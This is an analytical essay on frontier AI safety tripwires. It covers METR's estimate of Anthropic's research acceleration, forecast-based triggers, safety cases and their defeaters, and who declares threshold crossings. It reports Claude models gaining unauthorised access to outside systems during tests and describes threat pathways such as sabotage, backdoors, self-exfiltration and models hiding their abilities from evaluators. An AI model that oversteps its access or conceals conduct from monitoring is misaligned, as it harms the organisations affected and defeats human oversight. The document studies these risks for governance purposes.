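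METR combined these results with other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published report. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A fivefold acceleration, like the one in OpenAI's threshold, might be just as hard to measure precisely. If the range of 1.1 to 2.9 around METR's estimate grew in proportion, the true factor behind a measured 5 could be anywhere from about 2.9 to 7.6.

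### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A doubling counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration wasn't explained by the obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute.

Other causes are harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI had contributed a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus.

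The exact share of the speedup due to AI makes little difference under Anthropic's wording. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than a doubling, but AI would clearly be a substantial part of the cause. A stricter rule requiring AI to double the pace by itself would have required much better evidence than METR could find.

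Cotra read METR's report and Anthropic's policy together on 6 November and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She took "about twice" and "mostly due to AI" as enough to satisfy the policy. METR's comparison began in March 2024, while the policy asks about the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, which is a slightly different question. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may make the later increase look larger than it is.

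Four days after Cotra, Anthropic reached the same verdict, but based it on forecasts and its overall rate of progress. It stated in its filing that the determination was not based on what it had observed from current models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. So the disagreement was mainly about what people had already seen. By 10 November, that hardly mattered for the tripwire, because an expected doubling was enough to trigger it.

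### Researchers speed up before models do

Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the pace of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Progress in capability comes from both better methods and more training compute. Cotra estimates that if compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. That range follows if better methods supplied between two thirds and half of past progress.

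Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so speeding up labour doesn't speed up discovery by the same factor. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. Doubling progress therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. The requirement rises as the easy discoveries run out, and she estimates that it is now perhaps ten times.

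Turned around, the same model shows why labour is the better place for an early alarm. Before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, it gives these results:

| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Overall pace if methods supplied half of past progress | Overall pace if methods supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 2 times | 2.3 times |

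A tripwire set at a doubling of labour would go off when overall progress was only 20 to 30 per cent faster, before most of the acceleration had happened.

Measuring labour accurately is the hard part. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra points out that this roughly matches her figure of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

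The word "productive" is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. The post considered a gain of that size very unlikely for the model then in use. Someone who writes code four times faster but spends half the day on other work saves less than 40 per cent of the day. Randomised trials such as METR's eight-hour research task are much better for a tripwire than polls, and a company could repeat them every few months.

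### What Anthropic did at the threshold

Anthropic had finished part of its response before the declaration. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February of matching the combined ability of all its bug bounty participants to find jailbreaks for the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The deadline was 1 January 2027. It met the goal with an automated system on 6 October, five weeks before the determination, so this part of the response added no delay.

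Other parts were still plans. The promised logs of development work are part of what the policy calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic also uses AI to look for security threats from insiders, including AI systems. According to the second amendment, this is needed because Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of the research, and those processes may become hard for any group of people to understand or control. Anthropic was also still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

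Anthropic has separately promised to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. If they are already in place when the next threshold approaches, nobody has to spend weeks arranging an investigation, which could greatly reduce the measuring delay.

The pause on general releases came on 30 November, 20 days after the determination and 138 days after the date by which METR thought a crossing was plausible. The pause fits the danger rather poorly, because the threshold concerns AI that speeds up research inside the company, and researchers there can keep using unreleased models. Pausing releases might free staff for safety work, but by itself it doesn't slow the process of models helping to build their successors. Kaplan wrote four days later that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A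 response aimed at that danger would have to restrict internal use or slow internal research.

Anthropic had also taken steps that its tripwire did not require. In September, Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's investigation was under way at the time, and that METR found Anthropic's own development was running about twice as fast as a year earlier.

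### Forecasts as triggers

Anthropic's threshold used the word "expect", which usefully allowed a forecast to trigger it. Much of the evidence about the pace of research is, in the filing's phrase, "derived from lagging indicators". By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is months old. A forecast lets the company act before those results arrive, and in this case it let Anthropic declare the threshold crossed while people were still arguing about whether it had been.

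A forecast is much harder to check. METR could examine the benchmark scores and try other assumptions, but the filing doesn't name the future models behind the forecast, or give a date or a size for the expected speed-up. Outsiders can accept the verdict because it goes against the company's commercial interest, but they would have no such reason to accept a forecast that the line was still far away.

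Forecasts can also be too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these risks, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A tripwire that relied on such forecasts alone would not have fired. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A good trigger condition can therefore be met by either a forecast or an observation, as Anthropic's can, so that a poor forecast can't delay an alarm that measurements would have set off.

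A trigger that depends on what a company "expects" also needs a date and a probability. Nearly everyone at an AI company expects research to double in pace eventually, so without a date the condition is met as soon as it is written. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", the company can ignore a 40 per cent chance of a doubling next month.

The timing rule supplies the date. If the delays total six months, the company needs to look at least six months ahead. The probability depends on the cost of responding, and is 20 per cent for a measure that costs a fifth as much as the harm it would prevent. With those illustrative figures, the condition might read:

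> The company meets this condition if it estimates at least a 20 per cent chance that the pace of research will double within the next six months, or if the upper end of the measured range has already reached a doubling.

METR's October measurement would easily have met the second half of the trigger condition, since its interval ran up to 2.8. Anthropic's private report would probably have met the first half earlier, in August, because a company that thinks it has plausibly passed a doubling already can hardly put the chance of passing one in the next six months below 20 per cent.

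The company could make its forecasts checkable by giving them to an outside evaluator before each model finishes training. The forecasts should include results that will soon be known, such as the next model's score on the capabilities index. If actual scores are repeatedly above the company's forecast range, the evaluator learns within a few months that the forecasts are too low, well before the forecast of a doubling can be checked. The evaluator could then require the company to use a higher estimate.

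A company should need more than a new forecast to lift its safeguards. If a forecast of 25 per cent starts them and a revised forecast of 15 per cent ends them, the company can end them by revising its forecast, without any new evidence about its models. It could instead keep the safeguards until measurements from at least two further models put the whole range below a doubling. If the original forecast proved wrong, the company would then have kept unnecessary safeguards for a few months.

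## Conditions that overturn a safety case

A company whose model has crossed a threshold usually keeps working on it because the company has an argument that the model is still safe. A new finding can invalidate that argument even if the model hasn't changed. The company might learn, for example, that its monitoring never covered half of the model's users. Such a finding works as a trigger condition only if the company has said beforehand which findings would count and what it would do in response.

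### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and hospitals have since followed. A common format has three parts: claims about the system, evidence (such as test results, logs and expert opinions), and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

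*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a broad claim into smaller ones. For example, a developer might split the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into one claim for each type of attack. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test, such as that a model is bad at finding software flaws, with an easier one, such as that it fails a set of flaw-finding exercises.

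Each step relies on a side-claim, such as that the list of attacks is complete or that the exercises resemble real work. Side-claims are easy to neglect, and Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for some of theirs, including the claim that they have identified every key reason a test might underestimate a model.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a belief. If a wall looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a painter's statement that she painted the wall white. An undercutting defeater removes the original support without favouring the opposite. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall can no longer trust its appearance, but the wall may still be red.

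Suppose a developer initially estimates a 60 per cent chance that its model is too weak to help attackers, and a poor test score raises this to 95 per cent. If the developer then learns that a software fault kept the model from using its tools, the score is no longer evidence and the estimate returns to 60 per cent. If a researcher instead shows the model breaking into a well-defended system, the estimate drops to nearly zero.

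In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey but still agreed that the risk was very low, so the criticism was an undercutting defeater.

Evidence that a safety claim is false (a rebutting defeater) often appears when the harm occurs, whereas evidence that undermines the support for the claim (an undercutting defeater) can appear long before. Most of a company's early warnings will therefore be undercutting defeaters, which are easier to dismiss because nothing bad has happened yet. A company that loses its support for a claim no longer knows whether the claim is true, and its policy should treat this like any other undetermined result.

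### Confidence from answered doubts

Eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds confidence by removing reasons for doubt. To show that a lamp will light, an engineer lists what could prevent it, such as a dead bulb, a loose wire or a power cut, and checks each one. The engineer records progress as a count, so 2|3 means two of the three doubts have been eliminated. Retesting the same bulb does not raise the count, which is an advantage over accumulating favourable results.

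The count can mislead because doubts differ in importance. Suppose a safety claim faces five independent doubts, four with a 1 per cent chance of being true and one with a 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one is true is about 23 per cent. Eliminating the four small doubts gives a count of 4|5 but lowers this chance only to 20 per cent, while eliminating just the large one gives 1|5 and lowers it to 4 per cent.

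The ratio also gets worse when somebody finds a new doubt, even though the engineers then know more than before. A company that wanted a good ratio would therefore have a reason to stop looking for doubts.

Assurance 2.0, a more recent method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has engineers examine a safety case from three views. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a positive view, in which engineers check the logic and evidence, and a negative view, in which they search for defeaters. In the third view, they judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable, which accounts for the size of each doubt better than counting doubts does. The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no further information should change the decision. A developer with that much confidence can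 still specify which finding would change its mind.

### The cyber inability argument

An inability argument claims that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template of one for cyberattacks. Its main claims, simplified, are:

- The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it as planned.
- It poses no such risk through conventional attacks, which resemble known ones, or through novel attacks.
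- It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.
- It scores below the apprentice level on two sets of exercises, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them.
- The exercises and their pass marks are good stand-ins for real attacks.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability, and the model didn't hide any of it.

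The claim about the non-expert is one example from a longer list of attackers, methods and targets. The developer has to test at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Nobody could honestly make this argument for Astra, which has met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models. The template is still useful for weaker models. Its defeaters make a good exercise because Goemans and colleagues labelled them but left several undeveloped.

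A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so its claim about novel attacks relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This claim has two defeaters. An attack could do its harm before anyone notices and responds, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market.

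Feakins and colleagues object that the template offers evidence for this claim but no argument connecting the two. This gap matters because a plan for responding to a new kind of attack is not evidence that the model can't make one possible. At most, the plan supports the weaker claim that the developer would contain the attack in time.

Both defeaters undercut that weaker claim. To turn them into alarms, a developer could adopt rules like these, with invented figures:

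| | Harm comes before the response | The developer won't withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Observable sign | Time from the first malicious use to shutdown, in real incidents and surprise drills | Staff miss a deadline in the emergency procedure, or a manager overrides it |
| Limit | More than four hours, once | Once |
| Who watches | A government cyber agency, which also runs the drills | An outside evaluator who can read the incident log |
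| Consequence | Within a day, the developer limits the model to vetted users until it passes two drills in a row | The developer drops the claim, and releases no new model whose safety case relies on the emergency procedure |

The limit should be based on the speed of the attacks the developer fears. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. No shutdown procedure would be quick enough for an attack like that, so the developer would need to block it another way. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can't take the model offline, and the first defeater is true from the day of release.

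The second defeater, as Goemans and colleagues word it, describes a pressure that always exists, whether or not anyone gives in to it. The rule in the table tests whether people have given in. It uses the record of real incidents rather than surprise drills, which would be a weak test because a short shutdown costs the company much less than withdrawing a popular product.

### Dynamic safety cases

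In December 2024, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI and demonstrated them on the cyber template. Engineers in other industries typically finish a safety case before release and seldom update it afterwards, because doing so by hand is slow and expensive. The proposal uses a tool from self-driving cars called a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit, attached to a particular claim. When the measurement passes the limit, software flags the claim so that people can revise the case.

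For example, the claim that testers drew out the model's full ability could have an indicator based on outsiders' results. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards for better ways to elicit similar models. Suppose the apprentice level is 50 per cent on the exercises, the developer's testers got 30, and the indicator's limit is 40. If an outsider publishes a method that gets 43, the claim fails. The developer can then no longer use its own score to show that the model is below the apprentice level, and every broader claim that depends on that score also loses support.

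The model hasn't reached 50 per cent, so there is still time to act. But the proposal automates only part of the revision, and a flag doesn't stop anyone from using the model. If the developer can leave a claim flagged for months, the software documents the doubt better but doesn't get it resolved. Each indicator needs a deadline and a default, such as a return to the previous release's restrictions if nobody has repaired the argument within two weeks.

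### How listed defeaters become inert

Barrett and colleagues tested their methods on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that share workplaces with people. Their safety case includes a table of 18 defeaters. One is marked as superseded, and the other 17 are unresolved, including several they rate as highly severe.

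The team writes that the presence of open defeaters "should not be treated as evidence that the case will fail", since an open defeater shows where the case needs more work. This is reasonable for a draft. The team had also changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in more controls and evidence, so nobody was going to rely on the case to put robots among workers. But in a safety case for a release, the same sentence would mean that no defeater in the table could block the release. A stricter rule would forbid deployment while any highly severe defeater is open.

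Some defeaters can't be triggered because of how they are worded. One in the table is that using the agent may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, but nobody can say whether a change they can't foresee has happened. The company could instead track how long its engineers spend checking each piece of the agent's code, and restore stricter checks if that time falls by half. Another entry is that the case never defines "basic situational awareness" precisely enough to determine what would defeat a claim about it.

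Answers to defeaters can have the same fault. Goemans and colleagues worry that attackers may know better elicitation methods than the testers, so they propose making the thresholds "sufficiently conservative". No observation could show that this had failed, because the developer could always say the margin was sufficient given what it knew at the time. Specifying a margin of 20 points would fix this, because the margin fails if anyone finds a method that raises the score by more than 20 points.

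A developer can also answer a defeater by making the safety case rely on a different argument. RobotCorp's case began with Google DeepMind's argument that its model was incapable of serious scheming, meaning it couldn't secretly work against the people using it. That argument covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight. Reviewers took "severe harm" in that argument to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. Eleven of the 18 defeaters concern this inherited argument. The team added controls on the agent, then judged that several of the defeaters mattered less because the case now relied mainly on the controls.

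Moving a safety case to a new argument can improve it. The team dropped an assumption that oversight designed for people would work equally well on an AI agent, and replaced it with stricter mechanisms. But it had not yet gathered evidence that the new controls worked, and one open defeater is that the agent might act faster than its overseers can respond. The case had therefore gone from relying on an argument with weak evidence to relying on one with none so far. The team acknowledges this and plans to delete the inherited argument. A move like this should count as an answer only once there is evidence for the new argument.

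One of RobotCorp's rules would work well as a tripwire. Its safety case is valid for three months, and if the company switches to a new version of the model, the agent loses the right to merge code until someone revalidates the case. Anyone can check the version number, and the agent loses that right by default.

What a defeater can do also depends on when the developer writes its safety case. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on frontier AI mostly treats safety cases as justifications written after development, which risks "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wants to do. Aircraft engineers start the argument at the design stage. A doubt raised early can change how a developer trains its model, while one raised a week before release can only delay the launch, and the person who raised it will be under pressure to explain it away.

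Ryan Greenblatt is more sceptical. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues think making a good safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. Greenblatt's worry seems justified for any case whose defeaters could not realistically occur, because its writers have little reason to look for evidence against their conclusion.

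### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic made an argument of this kind in its August 2026 risk report, using eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. It raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent security incidents involving its models.

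The safety case depends most on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being detected. Several other claims depend on the inference that severe misalignment is unlikely because Anthropic hasn't seen any, and that inference works only if models couldn't have hidden it.

A rebutting defeater would be a harmful action that a model concealed from Anthropic's monitoring but that someone discovered another way. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility in advance in its list of limitations, but the heading there doesn't specify a threshold. A usable threshold might be a single deliberately concealed action that went unnoticed for more than 30 days.

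Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed a finding that undercuts part of the inference. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, it had reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

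Because the search had failed to cover those transcripts, a serious incident could go unnoticed for about seven months without any concealment. The miss is therefore not evidence that the model hid anything, but it does make the claim "we would have seen it" less convincing.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse. This is good evidence about unauthorised internet access but much weaker evidence about other misconduct, because the first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. A model that sabotaged a safety experiment inside the company might leave no such signs.

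Another claim is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, so known misalignment had affected real organisations. The four incidents had mitigating circumstances, since the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access and were connected to the internet because of an outside partner's mistake.

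Raising the rating was the right kind of response to new evidence. But outsiders can't tell from a "low" rating how much more evidence would change it again, such as whether it would take ten incidents or a single one in which a hospital lost a week of work. A company could state in advance, for example, that a second incident caused by the same known problem within six months would raise the rating by another level and require stricter limits on internal use.

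On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. Anthropic acknowledged in the risk report that it had not reviewed those transcripts, and on 9 September it was still planning to assess them. The claim about known misalignment therefore stood for weeks while evidence that might have overturned it went unreviewed. A better default would be to treat the claim as unsupported until somebody has read the transcripts.

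Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. It considers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors in code, or copying itself out of the company. A catastrophe by a ninth pathway would refute the claim. The four incidents don't fit any of the eight neatly, since the models broke into outside systems to complete a test. Anthropic could fairly reply that the pathways concern catastrophes and that these incidents weren't catastrophic, but then only a catastrophe could refute the claim. A more useful trigger would be any serious incident that fits none of the pathways, after which Anthropic would have a month to revise the list.

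METR reviewed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the section on automated research. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the misalignment review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

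Reviewers who have only the argument can spot a weak inference or an unsupported side-claim, but not an incident the company doesn't know about. Anthropic noticed the transcripts its first search had missed while it was gathering material to share with METR, so giving reviewers wider access can help even before they start reading.

### Defeaters that nobody foresaw

Any list of defeaters is incomplete and may omit some of the most important ones. Few people writing a safety case in January would have listed an evaluation partner leaving the internet connected. Goemans and colleagues think uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. A developer that promises to act only on listed defeaters could therefore keep its promise even when an unlisted one overturns its safety case.

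A more thorough search for risks leaves fewer surprises later. Barrett and colleagues compared the RobotCorp case with British guidance on human insiders who betray their employers. They found risks that the team had overlooked, including an AI agent that influences employees or helps another attacker gain access.

A developer can also estimate how many defeaters it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 defeaters, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so it probably found about half of all defeaters, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike and overlook the same defeaters, so at least one team should come from outside the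 company.

For the defeaters that remain, a safety case can include a general trigger based on surprise. Before testing a new model, the developer predicts 20 results, giving a range for each that it is 95 per cent sure will contain the result. On average, one result should fall outside its range. If the results are independent, four or more would do so by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. A developer that gets four or more wrong understands its model less well than it thought, and should suspend the safety case even if it can't yet say which claim is false.

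A similar rule can suspend the safety case after any incident above a stated severity that no listed defeater covers. The developer would sometimes lose a few weeks to a harmless incident. An expiry date like RobotCorp's three months is less disruptive and requires someone to review the case again even when nothing seems wrong.

These rules still depend on people recognising a surprise. Barrett and colleagues use the word "rupture" for a change so radical that the concepts behind a safety case stop applying, and their method has developers raise that possibility explicitly. If an AI system acted in ways its developer could not measure, its test results could all stay within the predicted ranges. A developer that suspects this no longer has grounds for relying on the safety case, even though none of the listed trigger conditions has been met.

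## Who declares a crossing and how the line can be moved

In most frameworks, the company that built a model also decides whether the model has crossed a line, and pays for whatever the decision requires. The company usually wrote the trigger condition too, and can rewrite it.

### The price of declaring

A safety measure is worth taking if the chance of a crossing is greater than *C*/*H*, the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. But a company that releases a dangerous model suffers only part of the damage, because most of it falls on other people. If the company bears a share *s* of the harm, its own interest favours acting only when the chance is above *C*/(*sH*). With the same invented costs as before, a harm of 100 units and a company that bears a quarter of it, the results are:

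| Measure | Cost | Worth taking for everyone above | Worth taking for the company above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor how people use the model | 2 | 2% | 8% |
| Limit risky uses to vetted people | 15 | 15% | 60% |
| Pause all work on the model | 60 | 60% | Never |

The company's bar is four times too high in every row. This hardly matters for monitoring, but it means no evidence would make a pause worthwhile for the company.

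Fear of exposure lowers the company's bar for acting. If outsiders discover an undeclared crossing with probability *q*, and the company then incurs a penalty *F* in fines, lawsuits and lost trust, it gains from acting when the chance is above *C*/(*sH* + *qF*). This matches the public's bar if *qF* is 75, which requires a penalty of 150 units if outsiders would discover half of all undeclared crossings, or 750 if they would discover only one in ten. Giving outsiders better access can therefore replace much heavier penalties.

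In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is very pessimistic about advanced AI, say they think the pressure affects the risk assessments themselves. In their view, an honest estimate of the total risk would put off investors and make policymakers question whether these companies should exist. They don't show that any particular verdict was dishonest, and companies have since revised the frameworks the paper reviewed. They also found that Anthropic's original policy included a promise, since dropped, to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Declaring a crossing that requires a pause will be more expensive for a company that hasn't prepared for one.

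Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both declared important crossings in 2026. Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to do so. It made its declaration in a securities filing, and American investors can sue over a filing that omits an important fact. Five days earlier, METR had published its findings on the pace of Anthropic's research. The declaration also committed Anthropic to fairly little, since the company was still working out what it implied.

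Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act on an obviously risky model even if it is technically below the threshold. He would still like them to honour a threshold when they think the crossing shouldn't count. If a company honours only the crossings it agrees with, it is relying on its current judgement, and the threshold adds little.

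### Four possible judges

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's managers and safety staff | They can see all the evidence at once | Their employer pays for a declaration |
| The company's board, or a trust | It can overrule the managers | It mostly sees what the managers show it |
| An outside evaluator | It has no stake in the release | It needs the company's permission to look |
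| A regulator | It can have legal powers to demand evidence and impose penalties | It may lack specialists or come under political pressure |

Having the board declare a crossing is only a modest improvement on leaving it to managers, because directors are also responsible for the company's finances. A trust whose members own no shares has less reason to avoid a verdict that would cost the company money, but it still depends on the company for information. Outsiders also need to know which body decides. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but a 2025 revision replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders no longer know whom to ask about a bad decision.

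Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company's outside evaluators need expertise and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. These criteria remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to be agreeable.

The company can also decline to invite an evaluator. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The refusal raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

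A regulator with legal powers wouldn't need an invitation, but governments are still deciding whether to create such powers. In a parliamentary exchange titled *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the MP David Reed asked whether the British government had discussed a proposal to let the American government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. The minister, Chris Elmore, answered on 3 December that Britain regularly discusses AI with the United States and that the AI Security Institute still tests leading models before release, but he didn't mention the proposal.

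These judges can also share the decision. A company could make the initial determination within a few days, and an outside evaluator could have the power to declare a crossing the company missed. Either could set off the tripwire, but the company couldn't cancel it alone. This would produce more false alarms than relying on one judge, so it suits measures that a company can reverse easily.

### What METR could see and publish

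METR's work in 2026 shows how much an evaluator's terms matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The terms and results of this and three later pieces of work were:

| Published | Subject | Basis | What the companies held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Misaligned agents at four companies | A pilot exercise with all four | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it |
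| May | Anthropic's February case on automated research | The report and some non-public material | No specific redactions for METR to assess, but much of Anthropic's evidence was unpublished |
| 20 October | Anthropic's August case on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Nothing, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review |
| 5 November | The pace of Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data and interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

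Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing from it. It removed much more from the November report, partly because METR had seen much more. So a low number of redactions may only mean that the evaluator saw little worth hiding.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains the newer terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR could also freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

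Because METR had the right to publish a verdict, it could say that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold in July, although the company's public report had put the acceleration below it. If Anthropic had been able to veto that verdict, the public would have had only the company's report.

METR's readers could examine the benchmark trends but not most of the evidence that had persuaded METR, so they still had to take the verdict largely on trust. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

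Anthropic described the redactions as protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety reason, because publishing a better training method could accelerate the AI race. But a company would also want to hide this information for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which motive was stronger.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and described it as a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

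Byrne has the better argument here. The danger of helping rivals is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it is a much weaker reason not to show it to someone who promises to keep it secret. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, and a parliamentary committee may not have the expertise to check METR's analysis. A second evaluator could check it better, working from the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publishing whether it agreed. Anthropic could also agree to release the redacted material after a year or two, when much of it would be too old to help a rival.

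Cotra wants evaluators to publish evidence as well as verdicts, so that other scientists can tell whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly. She also thinks most of companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. If she is right, even an evaluator with perfect access can't tell whether a company has crossed a vaguely worded line.

### Exceptions for a careless rival

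A company can declare a crossing and still apply weaker safeguards than people expected. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework covers the case where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires of itself, subject to these conditions:

- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain "more protective" than the other developer's.
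- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Public acknowledgement helps because it lets others challenge the decision. The comparison with the other developer also stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to stay above the other. But the comparison lets the least careful developer that has a comparable model set the minimum for everyone else.

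Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous attempts and a rival's stop 80 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop only 81 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. If the two companies' safeguards fail independently, this change raises the chance that an attacker who tries both models succeeds from about 21 per cent (1 − 0.99 × 0.80) to about 35 per cent (1 − 0.81 × 0.80). But if every attempt that gets past OpenAI's safeguards would also get past the rival's, the attacker's chance stays at 20 per cent.

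The condition about overall risk therefore depends on how much the two models' weaknesses overlap. Outside red teams could measure the overlap by trying the same attacks on both. But under the clause, OpenAI makes the assessment itself, while a competitor is gaining customers.

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allowed the company to consider marginal risk when deciding whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already make possible. It is a poor basis for a tripwire because small increases in risk from several developers can add up to a large one, just as small increases between releases can. It is still sensible to consider, since withholding a model does little good if everyone can use an equally dangerous one.

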